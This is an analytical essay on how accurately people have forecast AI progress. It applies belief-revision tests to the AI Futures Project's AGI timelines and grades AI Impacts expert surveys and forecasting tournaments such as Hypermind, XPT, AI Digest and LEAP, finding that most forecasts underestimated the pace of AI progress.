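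In principle, the same method could work for an AI company that names a single launch date. If being late hurts the company much more than being early, a company that leaves little margin is probably very sure of its date. But outsiders would need to know how much each kind of error hurts the company, and they usually don't.

### Testing forecasts before the outcome

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of advanced AI, but we can look at how forecasters revise them. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test based on the idea that people who learn from evidence should, on average, become more certain as they revise their beliefs. A forecaster who keeps making large revisions without becoming more certain may be reacting to noise.

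Augenblick and Rabin measure a forecaster's uncertainty about whether an event will happen as p(1 − p), where p is the probability she gives it. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when she is certain. They measure *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in p. If her initial beliefs are sound and she revises them correctly, her movement should on average equal the fall in p(1 − p).

Two coin tosses illustrate this. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty, p(1 − p), is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the uncertainty that the tosses removed.

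The algebra shows why this works. When a forecaster revises her probability from p to q:

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Her probability today should equal the probability she expects, on average, to hold tomorrow. If she expects to raise it, she should raise it now. So p − q should average zero whatever p is, and the whole expression should too. If the expression's average is positive across many forecasts, her probabilities tend to move back towards 50%. This means she was too sure of whichever answer she favoured, which is overprecision.

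Now suppose a forecaster says there is a 20% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2028. She later changes this to 50%, then 20%, then 60%. Her movement is:

0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.34

Meanwhile, p(1 − p) has risen by 0.08, from 0.16 to 0.24. She has changed her mind a lot and is less certain than when she started.

One series of this size can't show that she reasoned badly, since the evidence itself may have reversed twice. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer has less than a 5% chance of movement above 2.69. A more complicated proof lowers the threshold to 2.07, and their simulations suggest the true threshold is about 1.31. They recommend averaging over many series, and only when their total movement is at least 3, which would take about nine series like this one.

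Too little movement in a forecast is harder to interpret. A forecaster who dismisses evidence against her view will barely change her forecast while becoming unjustifiably certain. Until the outcome is known, her record may look just like that of someone who was right from the start.

When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts a lot for one event tended to do so for others. By contrast, the odds on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved about as much as they should have once the researchers removed changes that looked like trading noise. In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas find that professional economic forecasters also revise their predictions too much, and propose as an explanation that the forecasters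 are overconfident in their own information.

The test needs probabilities for a fixed event, and a series of expected dates isn't enough. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be likely for a rational person in some circumstances. A forecaster who moves her expected date by ten years may have overreacted if she was nearly certain of the old one, but not if she thought the milestone could take anywhere from two to two hundred years.

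To judge her, we would need her stated variance at each point, because squared changes in an expected date should on average equal the fall in that variance. Economists' forecasts contain this information, and Tracy, Clements and Rich (2024) used it to show that forecasters' stated variance falls as the target date approaches, as it should if they are learning. AI forecasters usually publish medians, which are even harder to test because the rule applies to means.

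### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full record of how its forecasts have changed. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The table shows the dates by which two of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought there was an even chance that AGI would exist. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasts made up to January 2026 come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Those for April 2026 are approximate and are inferred from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), in which the medians moved about a year and a half earlier.

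| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

The group's forecasts moved sharply again in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They also forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, an AI that a company would rather use alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

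Some of the apparent changes in the group's forecasts come from comparing different measures. The AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers compared the year it used to consider most likely with its new median, which made the delay look larger. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year, but his median was already 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

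Signed error has to be measured against a forecaster's central forecast, which a published scenario may not be. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, an estimate later raised to about 75%. If the scenario had been the AI 2027 team's central forecast, the team would have overestimated the pace. But they intended it to be faster than most of them expected, so some shortfall was likely even if their real forecasts were unbiased.

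It is also reasonable for a forecast to move somewhat later as time passes without AGI. If a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2025 to the end of 2034, her median is the end of 2029. If 2025 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, her median moves to the middle of 2030. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than this in 2025, so the passage of time can't explain all of the change.

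Lifland says he moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 partly because of corrections to the group's forecasting model. A forecaster can't know which mistakes she will find, but she can allow for finding some. If corrections keep moving her forecasts further than her ranges implied, those ranges were too narrow.

The 2026 revisions responded more to events. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited faster growth in AI's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an AI would need to be an Automated Coder, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

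By August he was slightly more confident, because three methods of extrapolation had given him similar dates. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The August update acknowledges that its authors could have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, though they tried to choose them without looking at the results first.

In November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model's distributions had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

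This is evidence that the model's forecast of the pace was too low, too confident, or both. But it is only one outcome. All three authors' versions of the model missed in the same direction, but they missed the same event, so we shouldn't count it as three errors. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true speed-up was at the bottom of that range, the model's forecast would have been much better. The 4% also came from the model alone, while the authors' overall forecasts include their own adjustments.

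A large revision can be the right response to new evidence. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI before 2028 at 10% and is waiting for a report on AI research. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the report will show a dramatic acceleration, which would raise her probability to 42%. Otherwise, her probability will fall to 2%. The weighted average of these outcomes is 10%, so her current forecast is consistent with what she expects to learn. If the report shows an acceleration, she should more than quadruple her probability at once. Her movement will then exceed the fall in her uncertainty, but in the more likely case it will be smaller than the fall, and the two are equal on average.

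*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) combines an experiment with data from betting and financial markets, and finds that people overreact to weak evidence but underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster who makes many small changes in response to minor news, and then too small a change after an important report, would be making both errors.

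Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people who revised their dates in November were making updates they should have made earlier. He agrees with the direction of the changes but worries that some people are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

If he is right about the delay, forecasters should tend to make successive revisions in the same direction as they gradually catch up with the evidence. Kokotajlo's revisions fit this pattern, since he moved his dates later four times from February 2025 to January 2026, then earlier in April, August and November 2026. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, a series of seven would have about an 11% chance of changing direction at most once, so this is only weak evidence of slow updating.

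The revision test can't show which error is present, because these forecasts switch between predicting an Automated Coder, a Superhuman AI Researcher and AGI. Since August, they have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the group was unclear about whether it was allowing for government intervention. To make the test possible, the group could publish a monthly probability that AGI will arrive before a fixed date, always under the same assumptions.

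## What surveys of AI researchers show

AI researchers' reputation for expecting too much too soon dates from the field's early years, when two of its founders made predictions that were decades too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

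In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed a collection of predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' predictions looked similar to those of non-experts. Critics still cite this record when they question newer surveys. The philosopher Émile Torres, quoted in BreezyScroll, said that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record".

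Famous predictions are a poor sample of what a field believed because people remember the ones that failed. In Michie's 1973 poll, 26 of the 63 answers put human-level AI more than 50 years away, or after 2023, so those researchers didn't expect it too soon. Finding out what researchers in general believe requires asking many of them the same question.

### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round, from December 2024.

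The survey goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the previous year's authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added four more venues and invited every author whose email address it could find. Respondents from the new venues answered much like the others, so the larger sample doesn't explain the changes in answers between those two rounds.

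Each respondent gives three points on a curve, as either years or probabilities. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to them, which gives a curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Only two numbers determine the curve's shape, so it can't always pass through all three points.

Grace and colleagues combine the respondents' curves by averaging their probabilities for each future year. The group's "50% date" is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put their own 50% dates 10, 25 and 200 years away, and each thinks the chance is the same every year until the event happens. The average of their curves reaches 50% after about 28 years, which is close to the middle answer of 25 years. Averaging the three dates would give 78 years.

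The averaged curve is wide for two reasons, which we can separate with a standard formula:

variance of the averaged curve = average variance of the individual curves + variance of the individual means

The width of the averaged curve depends on both how unsure individual researchers are and how much they disagree. Even if every researcher were certain of a different date, the curve could span a century, so we can't tell from its width whether individual researchers are overprecise.

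### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The survey's best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents get a question about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

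| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of full automation | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that the remaining wait had still shortened by about eight years, since six years had passed. Over the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the date moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts for narrower tasks moved by an average of only one year.

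The last two 50% dates in the table are 69 years apart, although the questions are nearly the same. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. AI Impacts gave the two questions to different people, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But it assigned the questions at random, so the two groups probably held similar views, and most of the gap must come from the questions.

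Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full automation question came after several about particular occupations, and thinking through those examples may have made automation seem harder. Despite the instructions, some respondents may also have taken full automation to mean that employers would actually adopt the machines.

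The statistical method may have added to the gap. People who gave probabilities for fixed periods answered for at most 50 years ahead, but a 50% date of 2116 is 93 years ahead. For those people, the part of the curve that matters most came from the gamma formula, not from their answers.

A smaller change of wording also shifted the forecasts. Respondents who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed periods gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years.

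| How the 2023 survey reached the estimate | Years until the 50% date |
|---|---|
| HLMI, naming years for given probabilities | 17 |
| Human level in one's own area, from past progress | 19 |
| HLMI, both formats combined | 24 |
| HLMI, giving probabilities for fixed periods | 34 |
| Full automation of labor | 93 |

The date that most people quote, 2047, comes from the third row. Other, equally reasonable questions would have produced 2040, 2057 or 2116, so 2047 is less precise than it looks.

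This makes it hard to say what would count as an error. Suppose machines become able to do every task and every job in 2060. Researchers' forecasts would have been 13 years too early on the HLMI question and 56 years too late on the full-automation question. The forecasts in all four HLMI and full-automation rows would be wrong in the same direction only if the machines arrived before 2040 or after 2116.

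Respondents to the 2016 survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it didn't arrive. A calibrated forecaster should expect that result nine times out of ten, so the 10% dates don't settle which kind of overconfidence distorts the forecasts.

### The mathematics forecast

The survey also asks about tasks narrow enough to check. In 2023, the hardest was to solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics without further human input. The question's main example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Respondents forecast a 50% chance that AI could do this by 2050, 27 years after the survey.

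Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median answer to this question in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. The median had moved about four years later despite another year of progress, but the respondents were different people, and a change of that size in such a distant forecast may be noise.

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Researchers had expected a wait of 30 years from the 2024 survey. It lasted 21 months, so their forecast was about 28 years too long.

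The question allows any long-standing problem that AI solved without human input. Even if this result doesn't count because people helped with it, AI had solved hundreds of other important long-standing problems by October, and it would be surprising if none of them qualified.

We can't tell from the 2054 date how likely researchers thought an early solution was. As a rough guide, someone who expects the same chance of a solution each year and has a median of 30 years should put the chance of one within 21 months at about 4%. The early solution shows that researchers underestimated the pace of progress on this question by a very large margin. It is weaker evidence that they were too certain, because a single 4% event is surprising but not impossible.

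Todd made the same mistake, although he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He gave a result like this only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

Researchers were also wrong about which tasks would be difficult. In 2023 they expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem or produce theorems for top journals about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. Moving all their forecasts earlier by the same number of years wouldn't have corrected the order.

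### Grading the other milestones

Some of the dates forecast in the 2016 survey have passed, and AI has already reached a few of the milestones in the 2023 survey. The table shows how the forecasts fared on eight milestones whose outcomes are fairly clear. These are a small selection from several dozen, so which kinds of task came early or late matters more than how many did.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% date | Outcome | Grade |
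|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | About 2020 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 | About right |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | No robot could do it by then | Late |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2016 | 2024 | Language models could by about 2023 | About right |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | Language models could by about 2023 | Early |
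| Build a website that takes payments | 2023 | By 2028 | AI agents can do this | On time or early |
| Fine-tune a language model unaided | 2023 | By 2028 | AI agents can do this | On time or early |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2023 | 2050 | Solved in 2026 | Early |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | No robot can do it | Not yet due |

That makes two about right, two clearly early, two on time or early, one late, and one that can't be graded yet. The late one requires a robot with good hands, while the early ones require only text.

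AI researchers' forecasts for automating physical jobs have also moved later. Grace and colleagues found that the forecast dates for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants were later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers' own jobs was earlier. Forecasts also moved later for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that could be compared with 2016.

A task's forecast date can move later in this survey for two opposite reasons, so the 15 later dates don't necessarily show that researchers overestimated the pace of progress. The date for folding laundry moved because the original date passed and no robot could do it. The date for poker would also have to move, even though a program had beaten the professionals on schedule, because AI Impacts kept asking about every task whether or not AI had already done it. The fitted curve starts on the day of the survey, so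 it cannot show that a task is already feasible. Treating the new dates as real forecasts would therefore make researchers appear to underestimate abilities they could already see.

The 2023 milestones have the reverse problem. Few of their 50% dates have passed, so nearly every one that we can mark as reached will be on time or early. We need to ask how many researchers expected AI to reach by now. Six of the 39 tasks had 50% dates more than ten years away:

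- deducing the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years)
- replicating a machine-learning paper (12)
- wiring a house (17)
- researching and writing a machine-learning paper (19)
- proving publishable theorems (22)
- solving a long-standing mathematical problem (27)

If each task's chance of being done stays the same from year to year, these dates imply that AI should have done about 0.7 of the six tasks on average by December 2026. If the tasks were also independent, AI had a 54% chance of doing at least one by then. So one very early success isn't surprising. The more surprising part is that it was the last task on the list, which had less than an 8% chance of being done by then.

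AI may well have done more than one of the six tasks. It now proves many important theorems, but the survey task also involves thinking of the theorems. Whether AI can write a paper that a leading conference would accept depends on who is judging. If AI had done three of the six tasks, the chance of that many would be under 3% according to the researchers' forecasts. But the tasks aren't independent. Two are mathematical and two involve machine-learning research, so better reasoning could bring several forward at once.

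### Can anyone grade "feasible"?

Grace and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible if a top lab could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any lab would want to. This definition makes it easier to prove that a forecast was too late than that it was too early. A demonstration shows that a task is feasible, and may have been for some time, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it isn't, since perhaps no lab tried. For example, an AI company with a year and a large budget might have built a laundry robot in 2022 that matched a shop worker, although nothing from that time suggests it.

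A record made up of demonstrations will therefore lean towards showing that researchers underestimated the pace of progress. However, the definition can't explain away the mathematics result. If an AI system solved the problem in September 2026, solving it was feasible by then at the latest, and any earlier date would make the researchers' error larger.

The wording of other milestones leaves more room for judgment. One is writing a story "good enough" to make the *New York Times* bestseller list, but the story doesn't have to make the list. Another is producing a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new one by a particular artist. Someone could test that, but the result would depend on which artist and listeners they chose. Testing for HLMI itself would require comparing machines with people on every task that people do for a living.

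A survey could avoid much of this by naming a public test and a judge, as forecasting tournaments do. But a public test is only a stand-in for the ability people care about.

### Who didn't answer

The surveys had response rates of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, which is normal for large surveys of experts. If researchers with unusual views about AI are more likely to respond, the averages will be wrong.

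To avoid attracting mainly enthusiasts for the subject, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, and in 2023 it offered respondents $50. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the survey.

Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 people who answered with 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who answered, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. Most such characteristics were not significantly associated with the date a person gave for HLMI.

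Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others did, and people in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. About 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave a region had studied in Asia. If we treat studying in Asia and living there as the same thing, correcting for the lower response rate would raise that share to about 46%. This would move the 50% date earlier by less than a year, which is trivial compared with the 17-year difference between the two answer formats.

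Bias is harder to measure when it comes from people's opinions affecting whether they reply, because nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, about 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In a discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the true share would be about 20%.

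The same arithmetic applies to dates. Suppose 10% of respondents had expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem by 2026, and people with this view were only a third as likely as other researchers to answer the survey. The share among all researchers would then be 25%. Most would still have expected a later date, so correcting for even this strong a bias would leave the median too late. The self-selection of optimists into AI research would push the median towards dates that are too early, but this effect evidently wasn't strong enough to prevent the error.

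### Were individual researchers too certain?

Half of the respondents give 80% intervals, but each person answers questions on only four of the tasks. Most of those tasks are still unresolved, so nobody has a long enough record to show whether their intervals are too narrow.

Pooling the answers would help a little. For each milestone that AI has reached, we could count how many of the 80% intervals contained the date. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so other researchers can do this. But around 250 people answered about each task, and each task has only one outcome, so if most of their intervals missed the mathematics result, that would still count as one surprise.

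We can also check for overprecision before any outcomes are known. If one researcher's interval runs from 2030 to 2040 and another's from 2060 to 2100, at least one of them must miss. For each of the 39 tasks, we could find the year that falls inside the largest share of the intervals. If that share averaged 60% across the tasks, coverage could not exceed 60% whatever happened, and the group would be overprecise.

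Grace and colleagues make a looser version of this argument when they note that respondents gave very different answers, which limits how many can be close to the truth. But different medians don't by themselves show overconfidence. If everyone's interval ran from a few years to a century, their medians could differ by decades and every interval could still contain the true date.

The effect of wording is similarly suggestive. If a researcher would have said 34 years instead of 17 had the question been turned around, her interval should be wide enough to allow for that. We can't tell from the two averages whether it was. The averaged curves for HLMI and full automation are wide enough to overlap a great deal, so the combined forecasts are quite uncertain, and quoting 2047 alone leaves that uncertainty out.

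### What researchers think of their own field

The surveys can't show overplacement because none of the published questions covers how well respondents think they forecast compared with other people. In the 2023 survey, 44% of those asked said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". But researchers can disagree with their colleagues without thinking they are better forecasters.

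AI Impacts also asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last for machines to take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. When asked about four particular jobs, respondents expected machines to take over AI research later than truck driving, shop work and surgery. They even gave a later date for AI research than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although machines should be able to do every task an AI researcher does by the time HLMI arrives.

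The researchers may have named the work they knew best, and they could still be right about AI research as a whole job. But they also expected humans to stay ahead in mathematics, and AI is already better at it than they thought it would be in 2045.

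## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels show

Forecasting tournaments are easier to score than surveys, and they often pay forecasters for accuracy. Since 2021, four tournaments and panels have collected forecasts of AI progress that we can now check. AI exceeded most of the central forecasts of its abilities. Some of the forecasters' ranges missed badly, but in the one contest that published individual results, people's ranges for benchmark scores were about the right width.

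### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The contest covered four benchmarks, or standard tests, each with a $5,000 prize pool. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June in each of the next four years. They gave probabilities for the whole range of scores, so we can check their ranges as well as their central forecasts. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results.

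| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool AI | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU scores were both above the group's 90% intervals. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated group would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so the same advances could have raised both scores.

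The size of the MATH error also depended on when one result was published. The 50.3% score came from a model called Minerva, whose results came out on the day of the deadline. The best score before that was about 7%. If Minerva's results had come out a day later, the contest would have recorded a forecast nearly six points too high instead of 38 points too low.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made some forecasters look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that, without this limit, his MMLU range would have included the result, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety to predict MATH scores for 2026, using software without the limit. In 2022, AI had already reached roughly the group's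 75th percentile for 2026.

In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected AI to score more than 50% on the MATH benchmark by 2025. His own forecast would have been less accurate than theirs.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, and they held up well. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th. The Hypermind forecasters got MATH right but again put MMLU much too low. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5% in July 2022, when Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing systems would already score 74.2%. His results show that someone who had underestimated the pace could correct this within a year without overshooting, though two outcomes are too few to show that he had become a good forecaster.

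### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the superforecasters and the experts had assigned to what AI achieved.

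| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four results would happen, but that treats the results as independent. If one cause determined all four, the chance could be much higher, though no higher than that of the least likely result, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results would then be much less surprising, but still unlikely under either group's forecasts.

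The superforecasters' main mistake was centring their ranges too low, rather than making them too narrow. In the tournament's first round, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, at about the time that Minerva scored 50.3%. They later raised their forecasts, but by August 2023 Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Steinhardt notes that the experts had given narrower ranges. Narrower ranges normally miss more often, so the experts looked better because they had expected more progress.

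The superforecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology, which suggests that general caution about change doesn't explain their AI forecasts. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts' forecasts were even further off, at $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

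EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

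The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. It would have done very poorly at forecasting MATH scores. A forecaster who concluded from the whole tournament that change is usually slow would have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey attracted people who expected fast progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports that half of the 421 participants expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Most came from AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. If people who expect HLMI soon also tend to overestimate progress over the next year, this group should have done so.

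The table shows their forecasts for the end of 2025. Participants could also give 80% intervals, and the last column shows how many of these contained the outcome.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
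| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, which is much better than people usually do in psychology experiments. The 81% figure may be slightly too high, because Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. Also, only about a third of participants gave intervals, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

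The median FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect, but partly by luck. While the survey was open, AI Digest updated the starting score from 2% to 24% because OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger model. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high after it, and these errors nearly canceled out when the two groups were combined.

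Forecasts of Cybench scores were too low partly because many participants thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, since such scores would attract scrutiny. A participant could therefore have been right about how good AI would be at hacking and still have forecast too low a score.

The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' combined rate was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth, which was actually about 4.8-fold.

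Participants overestimated public concern about technology, which is a different error from overestimating the pace of AI progress. They could have predicted correctly what AI would do and still overestimated how much Americans would worry about it.

Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. We therefore can't tell from one year's accuracy which group is right about HLMI.

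### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its first report covers 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute rewards accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

For many questions, panelists give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. If they are calibrated, half of the outcomes should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The table shows the median expert's answers about FrontierMath from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* alongside the scores that AI has reached so far.

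| Deadline | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 23.3% | 31% | 41.3% | 40.7% by the deadline |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 94% by September 2026 |

The 2025 result was just inside the range. The results for 2027 and 2030 are already above the range, and they cannot fall because the question is about the highest score reached by each deadline. If we treat the 2027 forecast as a bell curve, its standardised error is at least +1.6, and an outcome that high should happen only about 5% of the time.

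The experts had expected progress to slow. By the time they answered, the best score had risen from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. A straight line through those two points gives about 34% for the end of 2025, close to the experts' forecast of 31%, and 77% for the end of 2027, far above their forecast of 55%.

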